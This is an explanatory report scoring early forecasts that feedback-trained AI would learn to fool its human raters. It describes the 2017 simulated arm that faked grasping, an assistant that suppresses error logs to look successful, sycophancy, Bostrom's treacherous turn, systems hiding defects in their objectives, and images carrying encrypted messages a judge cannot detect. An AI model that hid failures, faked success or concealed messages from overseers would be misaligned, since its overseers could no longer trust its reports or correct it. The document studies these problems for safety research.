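# Early forecasts that AI would learn to fool its human raters, compared with what was later measured

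## How feedback training works and how a forecast about it can be scored

Feedback training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches an AI system to produce what people judge to be better. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to video games and simulated robots in 2017, and the release of ChatGPT later made it famous.

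Feedback training pushes a system towards human approval, and people sometimes approve of things that only look right. Between 2014 and 2019, several researchers warned that systems trained on approval would learn to mislead the people giving it. In an early case from 2017, a simulated robot arm learned to look as if it were grasping an object. To score the warnings as forecasts, we have to work out how much misleading the training itself causes, which requires understanding how the training works.

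### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop based on human comparisons. A *policy* (the system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions) controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, at first more or less at random. The software cut clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour and showed them in pairs to a *rater*, a person paid to judge them. The rater picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict those choices. The policy then trained by trial and error to get a high score from the reward model. As the policy's behaviour changed, the raters judged new clips.

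The reward model saves labour, because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice and no one can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues' raters saw less than 1% of what the policy did and spent three to five seconds comparing a typical pair. So for nearly all of the policy's training, the reward model scored its behaviour by predicting how humans would judge it.

Language models go through much the same process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between its answers, and then optimise the model against a reward model fitted to those preferences. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number.

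That number, r, has a precise meaning. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the scores are 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess.

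Training works backwards from raters' choices to scores. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones in 73 comparisons out of 100, the reward model learns to score confident answers about one point higher. The formula doesn't take into account why raters preferred them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people slip even on easy pairs. That is a reasonable way to handle carelessness, but it doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake, because the reward model can't distinguish a shared mistake from merit.

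### Three quantities and two gaps

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three things that are often conflated under the word "reward". The first is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, which may take experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is what raters approve, usually while working alone and under time pressure. The third is what the reward model predicts raters will approve, and it is the only one of the three that training uses directly.

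Suppose a policy answers questions about a long document. It might support a wrong answer with a quotation taken out of context, and a hurried rater might accept it. The rater has then approved something the developers don't want and come away with a false belief. The policy might instead string together stock phrases that happened to appear in many winning answers. The reward model scores the result highly, although any rater would reject it. In this case the reward model has mispredicted the raters' judgment, but no rater has been deceived.

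Christiano and colleagues ran into the second kind of failure when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Anyone watching would see that this was not good play.

The two gaps are connected because the reward model learns from raters and so learns their weaknesses. If rhetoric sways raters, the reward model will probably score it highly, and a policy that exploits the reward model may also convince people. Wen and colleagues point out that this isn't automatic. The policy never has direct access to the rater's judgement, so a trick that works on the reward model may not work on a person. A rising reward score is therefore poor evidence that people are being misled. Better evidence requires human judges and a separate way of knowing the right answer.

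### Four kinds of misleading

*Rater manipulation* here means behaviour that wins approval by giving the rater a false belief, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. The term covers several mechanisms that people often confuse, and a forecast about one may not hold for another.

Some tricks exploit limits on what the judge can see, so the judge reasons sensibly but from incomplete evidence. The 2017 arm is one example. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner one. An AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. An empty log might mean that the assistant never attempted the installation, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater gives too little weight to the second possibility, an empty log looks better than a visible error, and training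 favours hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues call the result "deceptive inflation". A policy shows it when the judge overestimates its performance by more than that of some reference policy, and it also looks better to the judge. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that is best by the judge's impressions but not by the true goal must inflate its performance, sacrifice some real performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes an idealised judge and perfect optimisation, so it explains why the incentive exists but doesn't measure how strong it is in practice.

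Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or giving in to a person at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. It doesn't depend on hidden information, because the person can read every word and still be pleased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as how often a model endorses a false belief revealed in the user's message, which is easier to measure. This definition excludes errors the model would make without a cue from the user. Sycophancy often confirms a false belief the person already had rather than creating a new one.

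A persuasive wrong answer is an incorrect output that a judge accepts as correct because of how it is presented. The judge may have no prior opinion and be motivated to get it right, but can't check the argument in the time available. The natural measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct. If judges see 100 wrong answers and accept 40, the rate is 40%. The overall approval rate is a worse measure because it also rises when answers get better.

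Deliberate deception is defined by why an output misleads, so it can overlap with all of the above. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may lack good information, it may have learned that agreement gets rewarded, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The output is the same in each case. To call it strategic, Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the person as a way to advance it, and chose the output on that basis. They think most present sycophancy is plausibly a side effect of training, though they allow that a more capable system could flatter strategically.

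Definitions of "deception" differ on whether it requires intent. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, applies the word to any system that systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth, whether or not it has a goal of doing so. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver act intentionally and not itself believe the claim. A forecast that AI systems "will deceive" their raters could therefore come true under the first definition and remain unproven under the second, even if everyone agreed about what the systems did.

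### Direction, size and onset

Three tests apply to the warnings. *Direction* asks whether feedback training increases misleading. *Size* asks by how much. *Onset* asks from when.

Direction and size concern the change that feedback training causes. The amount of misleading in the finished model is a different matter, because a language model can pick up plenty of bad habits from the text it was first trained on. Here are three invented systems, with the share of wrong answers that raters accept:

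| Invented system | Before feedback training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | +2 points |
| B | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| C | 45% | 30% | −15 points |

System A misleads raters most often after training, but feedback training contributed little to that. System B supports the warnings far better, even though its final rate is much lower. System C misleads raters more often than B, but it counts against the warnings because training made it mislead them less. Testing only the finished systems would rank them A, C, B, without showing whether feedback training was the cause.

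The size of the effect also depends on how the model behaved before training. Shapira and colleagues derive how optimisation shifts behaviour when the reward favours agreement. If answers endorsing a false belief always score one point above answers correcting it, and the strength of training in their formula is set to 1, the odds of an endorsing answer rise by a factor of about 2.72. A model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time moves to about 40%, while one that did so 1% of the time moves to under 3%. The same flaw in the reward therefore produces a change of about 20 percentage points in one model and less than 2 in the other. So there may have been no single effect size to forecast, and a result from one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for others trained the same way.

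The "before" model also has to be chosen carefully. It's cleaner to compare a model immediately before and after the feedback stage, as Wen and colleagues do, than to compare an assistant with its *base model*, the language model after pretraining on text and before any training as an assistant. The full path from base model to assistant now includes practice on example answers, feedback training, and often reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, so comparing the two mixes the effects of all of these. Base models are also awkward to test. When Lambert gave one the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then drifted into executive orders and calendar entries. Claims that rest on comparing a base model with an assistant therefore deserve less weight.

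Onset has at least three readings:

- the first case of any kind, including a simulated robot;
- the first measurement in a language model;
- the first documented effect on *users*, meaning people who use a deployed assistant and whose reactions may also feed its training.

These can fall years apart. An author who expected trouble only from very capable systems might be about right on the last reading but wrong on the first, because a crude system caused it early.

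### What a vague forecast can earn

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) say in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that standard accuracy measures need a numerical probability and an event defined well enough to tell whether it happened. They add that most real-world forecasts have neither. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the same problem in old predictions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 isn't, because nobody wrote down what counted as reliable.

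Words like "may" and "could" make a forecast harder to score, because the forecaster can claim success if the event happens and deny being wrong if it doesn't. Even a phrase that sounds like a probability carries little information. In a survey of 1,700 people, most put a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and 80%, according to *vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

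A warning without a number or a date can still get credit for predicting the right direction, but it can get little for size or onset. Direction alone is a fairly easy test because misleading behavior can only rise, fall or stay about the same, so a random guess would be right one time in three. A correct forecast deserves more credit if informed people at the time expected the opposite, for example that people would reward honesty and so make systems more honest. Open Philanthropy notes that this kind of baseline is rarely available for old forecasts.

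A forecast that feedback training makes models mislead people would miss on direction if, across several tasks and with real judges, feedback-trained models misled people no more than the same models did before that training. A forecast that treated misleading as the normal result of training on approval would miss on size if careful studies kept finding an effect of only a point or two, in contrived cases. A forecast would miss on onset if its stated date passed without the behaviour being found, or if the behaviour appeared in systems much weaker than the author thought necessary. A forecast that says only that misleading "could" happen can't miss on any of these, so it should get little credit for a hit.

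Once a behaviour has become famous, it's easy to search old papers for a line that resembles it and ignore the lines that match nothing that happened later. Each forecast should also be scored only against the kind of misleading it describes, so a warning about calculated deception shouldn't be counted as correct because a chatbot praises bad poetry. Open Philanthropy suggests a fair rule for ambiguous wording, which is that it can count as true if every reasonable interpretation of it is true. The date of a forecast matters too, because OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) made the grasping arm public that June, and an author writing in 2018 or 2019 could no longer forecast the first case of any kind. Such an author could still forecast whether the problem would carry over to language models, how large it would be there, and whether it would reach users.

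## The simulated arm that appeared to grasp, 2017

The grasping arm comes from the 2017 project in which Christiano and colleagues tested whether a modest amount of human judgement could replace a hand-written reward. They used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a hopping robot travel to the right, and seven Atari games. Each task and game has a known score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to check how well training had worked.

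Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a policy trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but the failure was obvious and nobody thought the policy could play.

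The project's best-known result, a backflip, took about 900 judgements, which required less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI, it also took about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers supplied the judgements themselves, so the backflip is weak evidence of how well contractors judge. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and thought the backflip it produced was much less elegant.

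The researchers knew that raters can only reward what they can see, so they removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large torques, which aren't visible in a video. They also told contractors to "[o]nly decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and gave them a "can't tell" button. These precautions help when a rater notices that something is missing, but not when a clip only looks complete.

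### What OpenAI reported, and what is not on record

OpenAI described the arm in its announcement of 13 June 2017, in a short passage on the method's challenges. The team wrote that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and that in some domains the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". In their example, a robot that was supposed to grasp items instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team said they addressed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge.

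Apart from an animation, the account includes little else. OpenAI didn't say how many training runs ended this way, how many people judged the clips, or whether those people were contractors or researchers. It also didn't say how long the raters were fooled, how anyone found out, or how often the arm grasped properly once the lines were in place.

Christiano and colleagues never mention the grasping arm in the conference version of the paper or in the longer version with appendices, so the paper doesn't fill these gaps and is the wrong source to cite for the arm. The closest task in their experiments is Reacher, in which a simulated arm has to bring a green dot close to a red one. It involves no grasping, and one of the researchers did the judging.

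This anecdote shows that a policy trained on human feedback can settle on a behaviour that looks like success to its human raters but isn't. The training must account for nearly all of that behaviour, because policies trained with this method start out acting at random, and a randomly moving arm would rarely hold its gripper between the camera and an object. The same inference is much harder for a language model, which already has habits when feedback training begins.

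The arm example doesn't show how common the failure was. It might have turned up in one run out of two or one out of two hundred, and OpenAI picked it because it illustrated a problem. The repair is only limited evidence that poor depth perception was the cause, since OpenAI published no comparison of runs with and without the lines. We also can't tell whether the original arm would have eventually grasped the object if it had trained for longer.

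### How a tie between two clips can favour the fake

Raters could not tell the fake grasp from a real one, so the arm could learn to fake it without raters preferring the fake.

Suppose raters compare a real grasp with a faked one and the two clips look alike. The raters split evenly, or they press "tie", which the software records as half a vote for each clip. The reward model fits these choices best when it predicts a 50% preference, which means equal scores under the preference formula from the previous section. More generally, if a share q of raters picks the real grasp, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(q / (1 − q)), which is zero when q = 50%.

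When a real grasp and a fake one score the same, training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier. In an invented example, raters prefer anything that looks like a grasp to an obvious miss 95% of the time. If a miss scores 0, anything that looks like a grasp scores ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln(19), or about 2.94. The arm succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a real grasp, but in 90% of its attempts to fake one by hovering in front of the object. Trying to grasp therefore averages 0.4 × 2.94 = 1.18, while hovering averages 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Training favours hovering, even though no rater has preferred a fake grasp to a real one.

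Now add the white lines, and let raters pick out the real grasp 95% of the time. The gap between real and fake becomes ln(19), about 2.94, and the fake scores no better than a miss. In-between cases are also worth working out:

| Raters pick the real grasp over the fake | Score gap | Score of a fake | Average for hovering | Average for trying to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 1.18 |
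| 75% | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.18 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |

In the middle row, raters get the comparison right three times out of four and the policy still learns to hover. With these numbers, they would have to be correct about 84% of the time before trying to grasp earned more reward than hovering. Raters who do better than chance can therefore still train a policy to fool them, if the honest behaviour is much harder than the imitation. The arm's real success rates are unknown, so the 84% is only illustrative.

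The gap of 2.94 also applies only to the plain formula. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, so their model never predicts a preference above 95%. A 95% preference would therefore keep pushing the two scores apart until other constraints on the model stopped them. A 90% preference would give a gap of ln(17), about 2.8.

### Why collecting more feedback doesn't fix it

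In the longer version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues claim that collecting feedback throughout training improves performance and prevents the agent from "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". In the conference version, they say only that feedback needs to be intertwined with the reinforcement learning.

There is good reason to believe some version of this. A policy sometimes develops a strange behaviour that the reward model overrates because its training data contained nothing similar. If raters keep judging fresh clips, they soon see the behaviour and vote it down, and the reward model is then trained on their votes. The pointless Pong rallies described earlier arose when the researchers switched this process off.

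The process corrects the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but it can't correct mistakes the raters make themselves. Raters shown new clips of the hovering arm still can't judge depth, so they again prefer hovering to an obvious miss 95 times out of 100 and split evenly between hovering and a real grasp. The reward model was already predicting both results, so another thousand comparisons would add evidence for its scores without changing them.

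How the software chose clips could make this worse. It drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent raters the pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. This is a sensible use of raters' time, but the disagreement reflects uncertainty about what raters will choose. Once all three models have learned that raters like the hovering arm, the software is less likely to send raters pairs that feature it.

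The evidence for the claim is limited in a related way, because Christiano and colleagues used synthetic judgements, which a program generated from the true score, to compare continuous feedback with feedback collected only at the start. Such a program can't be fooled, so the comparison supports the claim about errors in the reward model but couldn't reveal errors in the rater. In the case of the arm, people fixed the problem by changing the picture, and more votes on the old picture wouldn't have fixed it.

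### The formal account of 2024

In 2024, Lang and colleagues developed a general theory of raters who see only part of what happens, a condition known as partial observability. They cite OpenAI's arm as an earlier case of evaluators misreading what they saw. For each run of a policy, their theory uses the run's true value, G, and the value a rater would estimate from the visible part, G_obs. When two different situations look the same to a rater, the estimate is an average over both, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

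If G_obs is higher than G, the difference is an overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is an underestimation error. Averaging over many runs gives each policy a true performance, J, and an apparent performance, J_obs. Ordinary feedback training pushes J_obs up, and two kinds of bad behaviour can follow:

- *Deceptive inflation*, which the previous section described in words, means a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than some reference policy.
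- *Overjustification* means a lower average underestimation error and a lower J than the reference. In other words, the policy corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but the work suffers.

The reference is normally the policy that is best by the true goal. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained both ideas to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using stories about being told to clean the house as a child. His example of deceptive inflation was sweeping dirt under the couch, and his example of overjustification was carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, would see him working.

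In the software-installation example from the previous section, Lang and colleagues have an assistant install a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and then decide whether to attempt a second package, CUDA. The total becomes 11 if CUDA installs, −4 if it fails and the log shows the failure, and −5 if it fails and suppressed error messages hide the failure. The last total is lowest because people dislike hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

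Suppose the second installation works half the time. If the assistant logs its errors, the true average is half of 11 plus half of −4, which is 3.5. If it hides them, the true average is half of 11 plus half of −5, which is 3, so logging is better.

But the rater sees only the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after installing the driver (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5). A rater who thinks these are equally likely will value the log at −2. A hidden failure therefore looks 3 points better than it is, and 2 points better than a logged error. To the rater, hiding errors appears to average 4.5 (half of 11 plus half of −2), compared with 3.5 for logging them. Training therefore favors the assistant that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

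More suspicion would help here. If the rater thought that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure, the honest log would look better and training would choose it. But suspicion has a cost of its own, which appears when the second package is hard to install. Suppose it works only 10% of the time and the rater believes that 90% of silent logs conceal a failure. The formulas then give the values in the last two columns:

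| What the assistant does after the driver | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, the assistant should stop, but stopping leaves a silent log, and this rater assumes the worst about silent logs. Training therefore selects an assistant that makes a nearly hopeless attempt and logs the failure, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than apparent concealment. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, ordinary feedback training doesn't reach the right policy, however suspicious the rater is. When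 they ran the training with a simulated rater, the resulting assistant made the choices predicted in the table in both cases.

The researchers also gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the rater could see and believe. In the second case the assistant now stopped, as it should, although the researchers attributed this partly to luck. In the first case it went on hiding errors, which shows that knowing a rater's limits exactly isn't always enough to work out what the rater wants. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices never establish that a success with suppressed messages is worth no more than one without.

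The arm mostly fits this theory. A real grasp and a fake one looked much the same, and raters overestimated the chance that a grasp was real. The white lines changed what raters could see, which avoids the problem of adjusting how suspicious they are. But deceptive inflation requires the misleading policy to look *better* than the reference. If the arm could learn to grasp perfectly, and a perfect grasp looked just like a perfect fake, the two would look equally good, so the fake wouldn't count as deceptive inflation and the theorem wouldn't apply. If real grasping sometimes visibly fails, as in the invented numbers above, the fake does count, because hovering then looks better on average.

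The theory assumes perfect optimisation, so it doesn't cover a policy that adopts an easy fake on the way to learning something harder, as the arm may well have done.

### Whether "trick" is the right word

The method does not require the arm to know that someone is watching, though OpenAI's phrase "trick the evaluators" suggests that it does. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the policy received readings from the simulator and a score from the reward model, but no information about the person, the screen or the comparison. If the grasping arm had the same design, it had no obvious means of representing a rater's beliefs, and only a score that rose when the gripper was in a certain place could have trained it to do so. On this view, "trick" describes how the result felt to the people it fooled, and "the arm found a blind spot" would be more accurate.

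Emmons defends the word "deception". He told Filan that the paper's definition is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". He is willing to use the word if a policy learns by trial and error to do things that make people's beliefs less accurate, and does them because they bring it a better outcome.

One objection to this definition is that it makes deception depend on how gullible the audience is. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person who, for some reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It seems harsh to call that robot deceptive. He answered that the definition makes most sense for behaviour that an optimisation process has selected. The false belief is an accident if the robot opened the door for an unrelated reason, but it helps explain the behaviour if training kept the door-opening because the false belief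 earned approval.

Filan raised another objection that is harder to dismiss. The definition compares a policy with the best possible one, which might keep people unusually well informed. A policy could then count as deceptive merely for telling people less. Emmons agreed that the choice of reference policy matters a great deal. He and his co-authors had considered letting users of the definition choose their own, but decided it would be too easy to choose a bad one.

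Neither problem matters much for the arm. The natural comparison is with an arm that picks up the object, which leaves nobody with a false belief about whether it did. The hovering presumably survived training because raters took it for grasping. A moth with eyespots on its wings fools birds in the same way, without knowing what a bird is. "Trick" is a fair word for this kind of selected effect, and the arm is a clear case of rater manipulation as defined earlier.

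The arm's behaviour isn't evidence of deliberate deception, though. Moving the camera would have been one way to test for it. A policy that kept track of the viewer would shift its gripper to stay in the new line of sight, while one that had only learned a rewarding position would stay where it was, visibly not grasping the object, until new judgements retrained it. OpenAI didn't report trying this, and the arm doesn't confirm forecasts that AI systems would *plan* to deceive their raters.

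## What the warnings of 2014 to 2019 claimed

Some of the warnings that systems trained on approval would learn to mislead people came before OpenAI published the grasping arm example on 13 June 2017, and others came after.

The main authors, early and late, described how AI could learn to fool its human raters, but none estimated the size of the effect or the year it would appear. They differed considerably on the conditions required. Some expected trouble only from a system clever enough to plan against its developers. Others expected it from quite simple systems, wherever it is easier to produce something that looks good than to tell whether it is good.

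### Good behaviour as a strategy

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the most dramatic of these warnings in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines developers who confine a new AI to a test environment and release it once it has behaved well for long enough. But an AI with almost any goal would have reason to behave well in the test. If it understood its situation and wanted something its developers would never allow, it would cooperate while they could still switch it off, then stop cooperating once it was strong enough to resist them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

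In this scenario, raters are wrong about the system's goals, even though they may be right that each answer it gives during the test is accurate and helpful. To mislead them this way, the system needs goals that extend beyond the test, some model of how its developers will react, and the ability to follow a long plan. Bostrom thought weaker systems might well look safer as they grew smarter, which would encourage people to trust the next one. He gave no date for the treacherous turn.

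This makes the treacherous turn hard to test as a forecast. Before the turn, a scheming system and a harmless one behave the same way, so years of good behaviour wouldn't count against the forecast. A clumsy early deception would be only weak evidence for it, since an AI that is biding its time shouldn't be clumsy.

Bostrom also describes a scenario that doesn't require the AI to conceal anything. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy begins by doing useful work, because it has no other way to achieve that goal. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more reliably. This is closer to feedback training, because the goal stays the same while the AI gains an easier way to achieve it. But the scenario still requires an extremely capable system, and it doesn't give the sponsor a false belief about the AI's work.

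In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a shorter version of the concealment argument in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They point out that programmers who discover a mistake in a system's objective will want to repair it, which would stop the system from achieving its current objective. A system that is aware of this has a "natural incentive to conceal any defects in its objective function". They apply the argument to systems that can represent their programmers' beliefs and desires. The arm's policy was far from having this ability, since it probably received no information about its raters.

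### An early case for training on approval

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 experiments, was writing about "approval-directed" agents by November 2015 and was mostly hopeful about them. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

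Christiano compared relying on approval with giving an AI a goal to pursue by any means. If the goal is slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to hide the error, as in Bostrom's story. Approval seemed to him to "fail gracefully". If an apathetic Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly too, and people would soon notice, "unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake".

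The word "deliberately" fits the robot arm example poorly, because an honest overseer can reward concealment without meaning to. The arm's raters did so when they approved of a hovering gripper that concealed its failure to grasp.

Christiano partly anticipated this in an essay that recommends using approval. He wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval "might find those actions and take them". He made this forecast of rater manipulation in passing. But he also expected that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments" if Arthur learned from examples of Hugh's ratings.

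The two statements are compatible because Arthur could get an undeserved rating in two ways. He could influence Hugh, for instance by flattering him today so that Hugh rates more kindly tomorrow. Christiano's design removes the reason to do this, since Arthur scores each action only by the rating he predicts for that action. But Arthur could also pick an action that Hugh happens to misjudge without being influenced, and the basic design doesn't prevent that.

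As a remedy, Christiano proposed applying approval to the agent's reasoning as well. Arthur would take each step of his reasoning only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. One objection is that Hugh may misjudge the reasoning steps too. The standard form of feedback training described earlier scores finished outputs rather than reasoning steps, so it lacks this protection against the weakness Christiano conceded.

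### Why a more able judge can still miss things

It seems natural that a judge who is smarter than a system should be able to keep it honest. In the spring of 2016, Christiano explained why this doesn't follow, first under the name "informed oversight" and then as part of a wider problem he called reward engineering. The argument runs as follows:

1. A judge rates each output, y, and training pushes the system towards outputs with higher ratings. Call the rating R(y) and the output's real value U(y). The judge is at least as able as the system.
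2. The judge doesn't have to be perfect. It is enough that the system can't predict the judge's errors. If, for every output the system might choose, its best estimate of R(y) equals its best estimate of U(y), then the output with the highest expected rating is also the one with the highest expected value.
3. General ability doesn't guarantee this, because choosing an output creates information about it. The system has taken certain steps to arrive at y, and the judge usually sees only y.
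4. For some outputs, that information reveals that the rating will be too high. The expected rating is then the expected value plus a predictable error, e(y).
5. Training rewards the sum. It favours outputs that are good, and it also favours outputs with a large e(y).

Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls a rating that satisfies the second step an "efficient estimate" and gives the example of a partly completed Sudoku. The filled squares have value if they are consistent with some solution of the full puzzle. A system that has solved the puzzle already has this information, but a judge who sees only the filled squares may have to solve it to find out, even if she is a slightly better player than the system.

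Christiano's example was a system that is asked to draw an original picture and instead alters an existing one. To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose an honest attempt deserves 6 out of 10 and gets 6. A disguised copy deserves 2, because the task calls for originality, and it gets 2 if the judge recognises it but 9 if not. If the judge catches the copy with probability p, its average rating is 9 − 7p, which is higher than the honest attempt's 6 whenever p is below 3/7, or about 43%.

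Suppose the system copies one picture from a collection of a million, and the judge has time to look through 1,000. Then p is 0.1% and the copy averages 8.99. A judge who works ten times as fast raises p to 1%, but the copy still averages 8.93. To make copying a losing strategy, the judge would have to search about 430,000 pictures, while the system needs only one. Taylor and colleagues wrote that some bad actions are "easier to execute than they are to detect".

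Taylor and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the judge's intelligence doesn't help. A system that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of the image, where a picture without a message would contain random noise. Without the recipient's private key, the judge has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

As with the arm, the system doesn't need to understand that it is fooling anyone. If copying earns high ratings, trial and error will reinforce it.

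The obvious fix is to give the judge the missing information. If the system looked at a particular painting while it worked, developers can show the judge that painting, and the judge can check for copying by comparing the two. But if the network memorised the painting during training, there is no lookup to show. Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with each output, such as a list of the works a story borrows from. An honest report sometimes lowers the rating, so a system trained only for approval would do better to leave out the plagiarised book. Developers therefore need to reward informative reports separately. They also need to decide what a report must cover, which is hard for kinds of cheating nobody has thought of yet.

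The argument is still in use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on using AI systems for safety research, warns that optimisation will concentrate an AI's mistakes among those "human reviewers are least likely to catch". The paper gives this as a reason to trust such research less than human work.

It is easy to read more into this than it supports. Imagine a system that produces 100 answers, of which 80 are right, 10 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. The judge accepts every right answer, catches nine in ten obvious errors and catches one in ten subtle ones. Training simply removes whatever she rejects:

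| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Obvious errors | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers | 20% | 11% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 82% |
| Answers both wrong and accepted, as a share of all answers | 10% | 9% |

The judge now accepts most of the wrong answers she sees, because nearly all of them are subtle. But the system gives fewer wrong answers, and it fools her slightly less often overall. Filtering alone therefore makes the remaining errors harder to catch without misleading her more often. She would be misled more often only if training favoured subtle errors over right answers, either because they are easier to produce or because judges like them more. The copied picture may well have both advantages. Finding out whether a language model's wrong answers do requires empirical evidence, because the informed oversight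 argument doesn't settle it.

### Two research agendas from 2016

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the most widely read of the early warnings. They aimed to describe accident risks in terms that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the theory that a busy robot uses more of them, it may pour bleach down the drain "in order to give the appearance of success". They call this reward hacking, and they were particularly concerned about rewards that come from a person, since the system then has an incentive to "coerce or harm them in order to get reward".

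Amodei and colleagues' discussion of oversight is closer to current feedback training. The designer may want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on a quicker signal, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. They warn that relying on this signal makes reward hacking worse, because a thorough inspection might reveal problems that are missed at a glance.

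They were more optimistic about combining many easily collected signals with a few thorough inspections. They expected the robot to avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because that would please a user at first glance but fail an inspection. They thought this approach might also encourage the system to communicate openly, since doing so would bring it more of the easily collected feedback on how it was doing.

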